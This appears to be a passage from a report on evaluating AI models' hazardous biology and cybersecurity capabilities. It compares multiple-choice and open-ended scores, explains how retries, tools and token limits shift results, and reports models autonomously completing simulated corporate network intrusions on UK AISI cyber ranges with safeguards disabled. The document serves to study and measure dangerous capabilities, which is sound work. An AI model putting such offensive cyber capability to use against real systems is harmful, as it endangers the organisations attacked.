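The human scores for three of the tests are upper limits, because SecureBio states only what score would exceed the experts' on each test (31%, 33% and 14%).

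On World Class Bio, which is open-ended, GPT-5.5 scores almost four times the biologists' mean. This is the strongest evidence here against the idea that models beat specialists only when they can see answer options. Yet the same model scores below the experts on ProtocolQA, which is also open-ended and covers common protocols.

The type of question and the choice of baseline probably explain this better than format does. World Class Bio draws on rare knowledge from many fields, so most biologists will be outside their own field for much of it. ProtocolQA covers common procedures that a working scientist may have carried out. The 54% is also the consensus of a group, which is a much higher bar than the mean of individuals. OpenAI's text on GPT-5.5 doesn't include the comparison with the median scientist at 42%, which would be the closer equivalent.

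Refusals make the models harder to rank. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2% on the World Class Bio questions it answered, but it refused about 16% of the questions. If refusals count as wrong, its score drops to about 53%, level with GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4 answered less than a tenth of the human-pathogen test, but did better than GPT-5.5 on the part it answered.

The marking of World Class Bio may also differ between reports. Beam's developer used a jury of three language models that decided by majority vote. All three were among the 13 models under test, so each helped to mark its own answers. The vote limits the effect of one biased juror, but the jury's scores aren't strictly comparable with SecureBio's. Marking was a smaller problem in the multiple-response tests, where some models copied a dollar sign from the answer template and the developer had to remove it so that the software would recognise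 their choices.

SecureBio's printed margins need the same caution as OpenAI's error bars. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's virology score a margin of 0.3 points either way, which fairly measures how stable the score is on these 322 questions. The uncertainty from which questions were chosen adds a margin of about 5.5 points, or about 10 on World Class Bio. The leads over specialists are still clear with these wider margins, but most of the differences between GPT-5.5 and the best open-weight models are not.

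### How much room is left

Two ceilings matter for these tests. The first is the highest score a perfect model could get, and the second is the best human score, above which a comparison with specialists can't measure further progress.

No score in the last table is close to 100%, but even a perfect model might score below 100% if the answer key contains errors. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the experts' key. All-or-nothing marking magnifies the effect of any errors. If the key were wrong on 2% of statements, a perfect model would be marked right on about 89% of six-statement questions, and if it were wrong on 5%, about 74%. GPT-5.5's 64.7% on the human-pathogen test may therefore be closer to the highest achievable score than it appears. Finding out would require checking the questions that the best models all miss.

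Models have already matched or passed human performance on most of the tests. GPT-5.5 beat every specialist on the three multiple-response tests and all but one specialist on World Class Bio. o1-preview reached human performance on the multiple-choice ProtocolQA in 2024, and GPT-4o did so on OpenAI's single-choice virology questions. GPT-5.5 Pro may have just done so on the tacit-knowledge test, but its 1.67-point lead over the consensus could be noise.

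Models still score below the group-consensus baseline on the open-ended ProtocolQA, and the models in the gpt-oss card scored below the 80th-percentile expert on TroubleshootingBench. Both tests ask for short answers about hands-on work, and both baselines are high. A developer could make either test look saturated sooner by changing only the baseline to the median expert.

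## Cybersecurity: from quiz questions to tasks

Cybersecurity testers can safely have a model attempt something close to a real attack. They build a sealed-off computer network, tell the model to break into it, and check whether it got in. Evaluators such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) now use tasks like this. Biology testers can ask a model how to fix a failed experiment, but they can't let it run a dangerous experiment to see whether it works.

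Earlier tests relied more on quizzes, and two studies compared quiz scores with and without answer options. Both tested models from 2024 or earlier, so the scores themselves are out of date.

### The same questions without their options

In a capture-the-flag competition, players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. Afterwards, they often publish write-ups of how they did it. In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) used 1,084 of these write-ups to build a test called CTFKnow. GPT-4 extracted the technical knowledge from each write-up and turned it into four-option questions. A DeepSeek model then removed anything that didn't fit the write-up, leaving 1,996 questions.

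The researchers made the open-ended version from the same items as the multiple-choice one, deleting the options and changing wording such as "which of the below" to "what". GPT-4-Turbo marked the open-ended replies, accepting a reply only if, without any changes, it would achieve the same effect as the reference answer.

| | With options | Without options | Drop in points | Drop that blind guessing explains |
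|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.9% | 51.9% | 34 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 50.7% | 37 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 79.2% | 35.4% | 44 | 16 |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 79.2% | 30.4% | 49 | 17 |
| Llama-3-70b | 86.5% | 36.8% | 50 | 16 |
| Human players | 63.3% | 32.7% | 31 | 17 |

The last column assumes that the open-ended score measures what the test-taker knows. Even under that assumption, blind guessing explains less than half of any model's drop. Ji and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but struggle to match it to a particular situation. That is plausible, but clues in the options could also explain some of the drop, because the study didn't test whether models could pick the right answer from the options alone. GPT-4 wrote the wrong options, so the correct ones, which came from real solutions, might have stood out. The researchers also don't mention removing questions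 that have several good answers when no options are given.

The drop differed a lot between models. Llama-3-70b scored slightly higher than GPT-4-Turbo with answer options and 15 points lower without them. With nearly 2,000 questions, a 15-point difference is too large to be due to chance.

The marking might explain part of this result. GPT-4-Turbo marked its own replies and the other models', so the researchers had a Qwen model also mark GPT-4-Turbo's replies. Qwen gave them 55.3%, slightly more than GPT-4-Turbo had. This is evidence that GPT-4-Turbo didn't favour its own answers. But the researchers checked only GPT-4-Turbo's replies this way, so the check doesn't show whether it marked the other models too harshly.

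The human scores come from five undergraduate-level players, who each had two hours to answer 90 questions with options and 30 without, an average of one minute per question. On ProtocolQA, specialists' and models' scores seemed to fall by about the same amount when the options were removed, but on CTFKnow every model's score fell more than the players' did. Mixtral went from 16 points above the players with options to 2 points below them without.

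The comparison between players and models is rough because the players' open-ended score is based on about 150 answers and has a margin of error of roughly 8 points. The researchers also marked the players' answers by hand because they expected a language model to grade people's short replies unfairly.

### SecBench's short-answer questions

*SecBench* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models on 44,823 multiple-choice and 3,087 short-answer questions about cybersecurity. Most of the questions came from a public question-writing contest. The two sets contain different questions, rather than the same questions with and without answer options.

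| Model | Multiple choice | Short answer | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89.5% | 89.2% | 0 |
| o1-mini | 90.5% | 87.5% | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 91.0% | 85.2% | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.8% | 82.5% | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 92.8% | 83.7% | 9 |
| Qwen2-72B | 92.4% | 82.1% | 10 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 86.1% | 74.8% | 11 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 86.4% | 74.8% | 12 |
| Hunyuan-Turbo | 94.3% | 82.1% | 12 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 89.6% | 75.0% | 15 |
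| Llama-3-8B | 77.7% | 62.4% | 15 |
| GLM-4-9B | 84.6% | 66.3% | 18 |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.9% | 68.1% | 21 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 86.4% | 65.2% | 21 |
| Qwen2-7B | 87.7% | 60.0% | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 79.1% | 44.8% | 34 |

Four of these models, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mixtral and Llama-3-70B, were also tested on CTFKnow. They lost 6 to 21 points on SecBench, compared with 37 to 50 on CTFKnow. The size of the drop evidently depends on the test as well as the model.

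Marking is probably a large part of the reason. In SecBench, GPT-4o-mini gave each short answer a mark from 0 to 10, so a model that earned 7 on every question would score 70%. Under CTFKnow's strict rule, the same replies might all score zero. SecBench marked multiple-choice questions more strictly than short answers. Some had more than one correct option, and a model earned nothing unless it picked exactly the right set.

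The two sets also differ in content. GPT-4 classified 63% of the short-answer questions as requiring reasoning, compared with 9% of the multiple-choice questions. Nearly all the short-answer questions are in Chinese, while a fifth of the multiple-choice questions are in English.

On the reasoning questions alone, four models (o1-preview, o1-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) scored higher on short answers than on multiple choice. These models also had the smallest drops overall. All four are OpenAI models, and one of them, GPT-4o-mini, marked the answers. They may have been better at writing answers, but the study can't rule out that GPT-4o-mini gave higher marks to replies that resembled its own. Jing and colleagues checked a small sample of its marks by hand and report no error rates.

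Llama-3-70B scored 20.6% on the English short-answer questions, while the much smaller Llama-3-8B scored 73.1%. The 70B model's low score looks like the result of a technical fault. There are only about 80 of these questions, so a fault would have had little effect on the overall score.

Outsiders can't easily repeat the comparison. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3,000 of SecBench's questions are public, including 270 short-answer questions, none of them in English.

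### Quiz scores and software settings

The same audit tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on eight cybersecurity benchmarks. It found that technical settings could matter more than the answer format. On one benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% because the test limited replies to five tokens, below the minimum limit accepted by the service hosting the model. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

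Even the way software reads a multiple-choice answer can change the result. On the RedSage-Bench benchmark, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% when software looked for the answer in its written reply, and 86.6% when software ranked the options by the probability the model gave them. Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% with the first method and 59.2% with the second. Berriche and colleagues say neither method is better in general.

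Some scores depended on how the tester handled unreadable replies. In one task, Gemma-4 gave two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct. The benchmark excluded the other 998 replies and reported a score of 100%, but counting them as wrong would give 0.2%.

WMDP-Cyber, the cybersecurity part of the WMDP benchmark, is another multiple-choice test. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, treats a score on four-option knowledge questions as an upper limit on what a model could recall without help. The CTFKnow results fit this, since all five models did worse without the options. The limit isn't guaranteed, because tempting wrong options or a badly configured test can push a multiple-choice score below what the model knows. If the limit does hold, WMDP-Cyber, like WMDP-Bio, can only be used to show that a model lacks knowledge.

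### A task with one checkable answer

Knowing the material isn't enough to break into a system. Models scored above 30% on CTFKnow's open-ended questions, but in earlier studies reviewed by Ji and colleagues, they solved no more than 30% of even the simpler capture-the-flag challenges. They often lacked the right software, couldn't install it, or failed to correct a program after it produced an error, problems that neither multiple-choice nor open-ended questions would have revealed.

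A capture-the-flag task tests the whole process. The model works in a sealed-off system and can type commands, run programs and read the results. When it finds the flag, it submits the text, and software checks it against the correct string.

Checking for a flag removes most of the marking problems of written answers. There are no options, so the model can't eliminate wrong ones or work backwards from the choices. Guessing is very unlikely to work, since even a flag of ten random lower-case letters has about 141 trillion possibilities. The marker doesn't need to judge whether two explanations mean the same thing, and a model that finds an unexpected solution still gets credit because it has the flag.

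Even when string comparison scores every flag correctly, the result can be misleading, because a model can get the right flag without showing the skill that the task was meant to test. Many challenges have public write-ups, so the model might remember the solution from its training data or find it online. It might also find a shortcut that the designer left open by mistake.

AISI also found single challenges too narrow. It says they test skills in isolation, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines (The Decoder, *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*). *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) adds that the usual challenges are too simple and largely ignore defenders' monitoring. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many computers.

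### Choices that still change a task score

Format still affects scores on tests without answer options, because the tester has to decide how much help the model gets, which tools it can use and how long it can work.

A tester can give hints or split a task into subtasks. Suppose a task has five stages, and a model has an 80% chance of completing any stage once it has reached it. Its score depends on how the tester runs and marks the task:

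| Method | Expected score |
|---|---|
| The tester sets up each stage separately, so an earlier failure doesn't matter | 80% |
| The model works through the stages in order and earns credit for each one completed | 54% |
| The model works through the stages in order and earns credit only for finishing | 33% |

The last figure is 0.8 to the fifth power. The model's ability is the same in all three rows, but its score ranges from 33% to 80%.

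AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" shows how partial credit changes a model's score. The range simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished, so it scored 50% on steps completed but zero on attacks completed.

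Tools can affect a model's score as much as answer options do. Ji and colleagues built a system called CTFAgent that gives a model extra software, a more interactive way to use it, and relevant passages from a library of technical knowledge. On a set of 100 challenges, these additions raised the number the same model solved from 39 to 73.

Limits on time or computation have a similar effect. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the institute normally allows 2.5 million tokens per task on its set of shorter challenges. This lets it compare models over time but understates what they can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the limit, and all six without it. On the ranges, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and thought that scores would probably still rise with more.

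### Repeated attempts

The number of attempts can turn a low success rate into a high score. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, it fails all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has a 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A tester who reports the average success rate would give the model 10%, while one who counts any success would probably mark the task as solved.

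| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% |
| 30% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

By the same calculation, a model with a 10% success rate will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, so ten failures are far fewer than the 29 needed to rule out that rate.

The formula applies to individual tasks, and applying it to the average success rate for a whole test can give a badly wrong result. Suppose a model averages 10% across ten tasks. If its success rate is 10% on every task, it should solve six or seven of them given ten attempts at each. If it always solves one task and can never solve the other nine, it will still solve only one.

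Irregular, a company that tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, reports both kinds of score. On its CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% but solved nine of the ten at least once, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Both figures are correct. The average is a better guide to how reliable the model is, while the nine out of ten is closer to what someone could achieve by trying until it worked. (The assessment doesn't say how many attempts the model had at each scenario.)

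A failed attempt on a real network might alert the defenders, who could then block the next one. The AISI ranges in use in mid-2026 had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so every attempt began with the same chance of success.

### Scores in 2026

Models have quickly become much better at cybersecurity tasks. They completed under 9% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and around 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed about 85% of them. No model could solve any of the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview solved 73% of them when given a larger budget, The Decoder reports.

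By May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, two equally good models with success rates near 45% would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished that range before, which makes a real improvement more likely. AISI points out that the higher scores came without the release of a new model.

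Some tests are no longer useful for comparing the best models because some models already get the highest possible score. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in AISI's set of shorter challenges every time, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. Goryachev (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Scored 100% on an AI Cybersecurity Benchmark*, reports that GPT-6 Astra got every point on ExploitBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%.

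Irregular's FrontierCyber leaves more room for improvement. It gives the model a goal on current, real software or hardware, with no weakness planted for it to find. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates "Critical" in cybersecurity, solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
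| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are predictions, and they don't match the results well. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. A pass mark defined as "solves hard challenges" would therefore depend on how well someone had predicted which challenges models would fail.

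On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a range with stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route into the protected part of the network. AISI gave the models only an objective. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

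A 24-hour time limit would have cut GPT-6 Astra's perfect score to below 50%, while GPT-6.2 Astra would still have succeeded in at least half of its runs. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours per run for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The results also don't mean that these models can break into any well-protected organisation. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The network was small and had automated protection, but nobody was watching for intruders. One of Windows' built-in defences was off because it didn't work properly in the simulation.

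The range also contained a shortcut that even a perfect marker couldn't detect. A configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, though they still had no login details. All the successful runs count as solved, but the task was somewhat easier than planned. AISI plans to correct the mistake and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. If scores from the outside position are lower, part of the difference will come from the new starting point rather than from a change in capability.

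## Can a score in one format be converted into the other?

The developer in the running example has a multiple-choice test with a pass mark of 60%, and a model that scores 66% with the options and 48% without them. If removing the options lowered every model's score by 18 points, the developer could lower the pass mark to 42% for the version without options. But the five models tested on CTFKnow lost between 34 and 50 points on the same questions, so one model's gap may be a poor guide to another's.

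Removing the options can change the scores of a group of models in three ways. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Can a score be converted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With options | 90% | 80% | 70% | |
| Without options, equal shift | 70% | 60% | 50% | Yes, by subtracting 20 points |
| Without options, same ranking | 80% | 55% | 50% | Roughly, with a line or curve fitted to many models |
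| Without options, new ranking | 55% | 65% | 50% | No, because a model that does better in one format may do worse in the other |

### How much the gap varies

Several studies have tested the same models in both formats. *From Small to Large* (2026) used 2,576 medical questions. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) used questions about the electricity industry and published the scores in slides for a 2025 meeting, *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting*. The study of news questions, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, reports the gap between formats for GPT-5 and most of the other models it tested.

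| Subject | Models | Average drop without options | Smallest and largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (CTFKnow) | 5 | 43 points | 34 and 50 |
| Medicine | 12 | 31 points | About 24 and 40 |
| Electricity industry | 4 | 27 points | 21 and 36 |
| News | 6 | 16 to 17 points | About 11 and 22 |

In every row, the largest drop in score was at least 11 points more than the smallest, so changing the format did not lower every model's score by the same amount.

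The medical study reports enough to calculate how far off a prediction of a model's open-ended score might be. Its significance test gives a value of 23.1, which is the average drop divided by its standard error. The standard error is the standard deviation of the drops divided by the square root of the number of models, 12, so the standard deviation is about 4.7 points. If a thirteenth model resembled the other twelve, its drop would fall within about 11 points of the average 95% of the time. A developer who knew only that this model scored 80% with the options could predict an open-ended score between 38% and 59%.

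In EPRI's results, four models that could search the web all scored 88% when given answer options. Without the options, GPT-5 scored 67%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 64%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 63% and Grok 4 52%. The same multiple-choice score therefore corresponded to scores from 52% to 67% without the options.

Some of that drop may come from the choice of questions. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reports that EPRI asked the same questions in both formats, but EPRI says it rewrote only a subset as open-ended. If that subset was harder, scores would have fallen even with the options left in. Grok 4 might also have done worse than the other models on that subset in multiple choice.

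The news study tested the same versions of Grok 4 and GPT-5, again with web search. Without the answer options, Grok 4 lost about 13 points and GPT-5 about 15, whereas on EPRI's questions Grok 4 lost 15 points more than GPT-5. So even for a single model, a developer can't measure the gap between formats in one subject and apply it to another.

The gap between formats can also disappear or reverse. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) gave five models 220 matched questions from several benchmarks, with and without answer options. Scores on MMLU were 9.2 points higher with the options, but scores on a test of factual recall about AI were only 1 point higher, which could be chance. On BBQ, a test of whether models rely on social stereotypes, all five models scored 3.3 to 9.2 points higher without the options.

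### Which models lose most

Small models often lose the most when the answer options are removed. In the news study, GPT-4o mini had the largest drop, about 22 points. *From Small to Large* found that small models score closer to large ones when the options are present. This is partly because blind guessing helps weak models most.

*Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* found nearly the opposite, with the biggest gaps among large models and reasoning models. So neither size nor ability reliably predicts a model's gap.

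A model's training may be a better guide to how its score changes between formats. In the medical study, models trained on medical data seemed to depend more on the answer options than general models did. But the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

In a controlled experiment for *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended questions. They wrote three versions of each question in every format, and a model had to get at least two of the three right. They kept 11,842 of the 80,694 original questions because the rest either didn't work in all four formats or failed later checks.

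The researchers then gave copies of one model, GLM4-9B, different kinds of extra training and tested them on questions that weren't in the training set.

| Extra training | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 26.6% | 21.1 points |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 26.6% | 26.6 points |
| 30% of questions in all four formats, the rest multiple choice | 51.6% | 30.7% | 20.9 points |
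| All questions in all four formats | 52.7% | 34.2% | 18.4 points |

Training on multiple-choice questions alone raised the multiple-choice score by 5.5 points and did not change the open-ended score. The copy with the best multiple-choice score had the lowest open-ended score, tied with the untrained model. The copy in the last row was trained on more examples than the others, but the copies in the second and third rows were trained on the same number, so the amount of training doesn't explain the difference between those two.

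These copies started as the same model, so a developer can change the gap between scores in the two formats without changing the underlying system much. A conversion worked out before the training would have turned the extra 5.5 points into an open-ended score higher than the real one.

The experiment also helps separate what a model knows from what it can do in a particular format. The untrained GLM4-9B solved 76.7% of the questions in at least one format but only 12.1% in all four. The first figure overstates what the model knows, because a model that guesses on three true-or-false questions gets at least two right half the time. Of the questions each model solved in at least one format, GLM4-9B solved 15.8% in all four and the larger GLM4-32B solved 28.9%, so the larger model was more consistent.

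Faulty rewriting probably accounts for some of the inconsistency. Human checkers judged that 91.7% of the rewritten questions kept the original answer. Rewriting errors would affect every row of the table, so they can't easily explain the differences between rows. The larger limitation is that the study covers only two older model families, GLM4 and Llama-3.1.

### Does the ranking hold?

In the news study, the six models ranked in the same order in both formats, regardless of which of three language models graded the answers. Their average multiple-choice scores over the two weeks of the main study ranged widely, from 69% to 96%, so a change of format was less likely to change their order.

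Rankings also changed with answer format in other studies. On CTFKnow, Llama-3-70b beat GPT-4-Turbo only when the options were shown. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* compared 17 models on questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond that had a single clear answer. Several models changed rank by more than chance would explain. On MMLU-Pro, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs fell when the options were removed, while small commercial models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. The researchers suggest that companies tune commercial models for conversation, where nobody supplies a list of answers.

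The same study shows why models can seem equal in one format but not in the other. On GPQA-Diamond, scores fell by more than 20 points without the options and the best model reached only 60%, which left more room for differences to appear. On BBQ, every model scored at least 97.5% without the options, so most of the differences appeared in multiple choice.

Even a stable ranking can hide a lot of disagreement about individual questions. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) tested five models on questions about long audio recordings and marked the open-ended answers with a rubric. After setting aside the 39% of cases where the written answer was partly right, the results were:

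| | Passed open-ended | Failed open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Right in multiple choice | 21% | 19% |
| Wrong in multiple choice | 6% | 15% |

The percentages are shares of all cases, including the partly right ones. The two formats gave different results in 25% of cases, but the differences went in both directions and partly cancelled out, so the overall scores differ by only 13 points. In one case where offering options lowered accuracy, all five models gave the right answer in their own words, but four of them then picked a more dramatic wrong option from the list.

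In this study, when a model got one multiple-choice question right and another wrong, its written answer to the first question earned the higher mark about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A developer therefore can't reliably use multiple-choice results to tell which open-ended questions a model would get right.

Some effects of format carry over from one model to another. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) compared lettered options with cloze scoring and found that different models tended to favour the same format on the same kind of task. A vote among some of the models could predict which format would suit a model that hadn't taken part. The direction of a format effect is therefore somewhat predictable, at least between those two formats, but this result doesn't give the size of the gap for open-ended answers.

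Overall, the evidence suggests that models of very different ability keep roughly the same ranking when the answer format changes, but models of similar ability often change order. Unfortunately, developers mostly need to compare close scores, such as a new model's score and a pass mark a few points away.

The evidence is thinnest for hazardous biology. RAND's test of biological software used the same questions in both formats, but its 32 plain questions are too few to show whether seven models with similar scores ranked differently in the two formats. SecureBio hasn't published matched scores for its virology test. Most of the named models in the other studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the studies graded open-ended answers in different ways, which could account for some of the variation between subjects.

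### What research on exams found

Researchers in educational measurement have spent decades asking whether multiple-choice and written exams measure the same underlying ability. Ross Traub reviewed the research in *On the Equivalence of the Traits Assessed by Multiple-Choice and Constructed-Response Tests* (1993) and found that the answer depended on the subject. The two formats seemed to measure different abilities in writing, but any difference in reading comprehension and mathematics was small.

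Michael Rodriguez (2003), in *Construct Equivalence of Multiple-Choice and Constructed-Response Items*, combined 56 correlations from 29 studies. Luck in either test makes a correlation look weaker than it should, so he corrected for it:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between test-takers. If two tests correlate at 0.76 and each has a reliability of 0.8, the correlation corrected for unreliability is 0.95. Rodriguez found that corrected correlations came close to 1 when both formats used the same question wording, but were lower when the questions differed, especially when the written test consisted of essays.

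If scores in two formats had a correlation of 1, both formats would rank people in the same order and a linear formula could convert one score into the other, but the scores could still differ. *How Question Types Reveal Student Thinking* (Hubbard and colleagues, 2017) compared free-response biology questions with questions that asked students to mark each of several statements true or false. Success rates in the two formats were correlated, but more students answered correctly when judging statements.

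Conversion looks feasible for people when both tests use the same questions, but it is riskier for AI models. A student who prepares for a multiple-choice exam usually learns some of the subject, whereas GLM4-9B improved at multiple choice without improving at open-ended questions. Exam studies also tend to include people of widely different ability, while leading AI models are often so close in ability that small differences in how they handle answer options can change their ranking.

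### Converting a pass mark

Estimating which score on one test form corresponds to a given score on another is called linking. A simple method, linear linking, uses a group of reference models that have taken both forms. If X is the multiple-choice form and Y the open-ended form, a multiple-choice mark of x becomes

y = mean of Y + (SD of Y / SD of X) × (x − mean of X)

where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. The formula keeps the mark the same number of standard deviations from the mean.

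Suppose the reference models average 70% with the options, with an SD of 10 points, and 50% without them, with an SD of 16. A mark of 80% is one SD above the multiple-choice mean, so it becomes one SD above the open-ended mean:

y = 50 + (16 / 10) × (80 − 70) = 66%

Subtracting the average gap of 20 points from a multiple-choice score of 80% would give 60%, which is too low because open-ended scores are more spread out. Below the mean, subtracting the gap gives a score that is too high. The running example's threshold of 60% becomes 34%, not 40%, so the model that scored 48% without the options would still be above the threshold under this conversion.

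The formula will produce an answer for any two tests, even a biology test and a spelling test. The correlation between the scores doesn't appear in it, so developers have to check separately that the conversion makes sense. Paul Holland and Neil Dorans, in their 2006 chapter *Linking and Equating*, give five requirements for treating two scores as interchangeable:

- Both forms measure the same construct.
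- Both forms are equally reliable.
- The conversion works in both directions, so if 80 becomes 66, then 66 becomes 80.
- A test-taker has no reason to prefer one form over the other.
- The conversion is the same for every group of test-takers.

Linear linking automatically satisfies the requirement about direction, but the other four depend on the tests and on who takes them. A model that is good at ruling out wrong options has an advantage on multiple choice, and the gaps measured so far differ between groups of models. In *Test Equating, Scaling, and Linking* (2014), Michael Kolen and Robert Brennan also ask whether both scores support the same conclusions and whether the testing conditions are alike. Multiple-choice and open-ended scores meet these requirements poorly, so a converted mark is an estimate and shouldn't be treated as equivalent to the original.

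### What breaks the link

A line fitted to the CTFKnow scores of GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Mixtral converts Llama-3-70b's multiple-choice score of 86.5% into an open-ended score of 50.5%, but Llama actually scored 36.8%. The same line converts the human players' multiple-choice score of 63.3% into −5.5%, but they actually scored 32.7%.

Extending a line far beyond its data can produce results like this negative score. The four models scored between 79% and 88% with the options, well above the players. The players' scores also fell less than the models' when the options were removed. For both reasons, a developer shouldn't use a relationship based on models' scores to convert an expert baseline.

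People are more often tempted to extend the line upwards, because new models tend to outscore the old ones. In the worked example, a score of 95% becomes 90%, but that figure is a guess if no reference model scored above 85% with the options. Scores near the top of a multiple-choice test are also the least informative. No line can be fitted to EPRI's four models, because they all scored 88%, so the SD of X is zero, and the formula divides by it.

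Having few reference models makes the line itself uncertain. If the scores follow roughly normal distributions, n models have taken both forms, r is the correlation between their scores, and the mark is z standard deviations from the mean, then

standard error of y = SD of Y × √((1 − r)(2 + (1 + r)z²) / n)

In the worked example, the converted mark of 66% has a margin of about 6 points either way with ten reference models and a correlation of 0.9. Forty models would reduce the margin to about 3 points. The formula assumes that the models are independent, but several versions from one developer may share much of their training, so ten models can provide less information than ten independent ones would.

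More reference models make the line more precise but don't bring individual models closer to it. With the same correlation of 0.9, the differences between open-ended scores and converted ones would still have a standard deviation of about 7 points. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation would be 16 points, and the conversion would be almost useless for judging a single model.

A new type of model can make an accurate link between formats inaccurate. In the Test Exploiters study, reasoning models gained more from the answer options than other models did, so a link based on non-reasoning models would predict open-ended scores that are too high for them. Suppose a threshold of 80% with the options has been converted to 66% without them. A new reasoning model that scores 82% with the options and 55% without them would pass the original threshold but miss the converted one by 11 points.

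### A sound bridging study

A bridging study collects the data for a link by giving the same test-takers both forms, which is easier with AI models than with people. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that every model can answer every question, which is rarely practical in human testing. Nothing from the first form carries over to the second either, as long as the tester starts a new session and keeps no memory between sessions.

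People remember questions they have already seen, so the developer can split the specialists' questions into two halves. One group of specialists answers the first half with options and the second half without, and another group does the reverse. Every question then has human answers in both formats, but nobody sees the same question twice. The developer should assign specialists to the groups at random, because otherwise a difference between the groups could look like an effect of format, which is a problem with ProtocolQA's human scores.

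The questions should be written as open-ended first, with the options added afterwards, so that none are lost in conversion. Specialists should write the wrong options, and the developer should check how current models score when shown only the options.

The reference models need to cover a wide range of ability, with some scoring above the pass mark and some below. They should come from many developers and include both reasoning and non-reasoning models. The developer should, where possible, use versions without refusal training. The same autograder should mark the answers from people and models, and specialists should check a sample from each group without knowing whether a person or a model wrote each answer.

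The most useful test of the link is to fit it without one family of models and see how well it predicts that family's open-ended scores. Repeating this for each family gives a realistic estimate of the error for a new model. If the errors are larger than the distance between typical scores and the pass mark, the developer shouldn't use the link. The link must also be the same for every group, so one that works for non-reasoning models but fails for reasoning models doesn't qualify.

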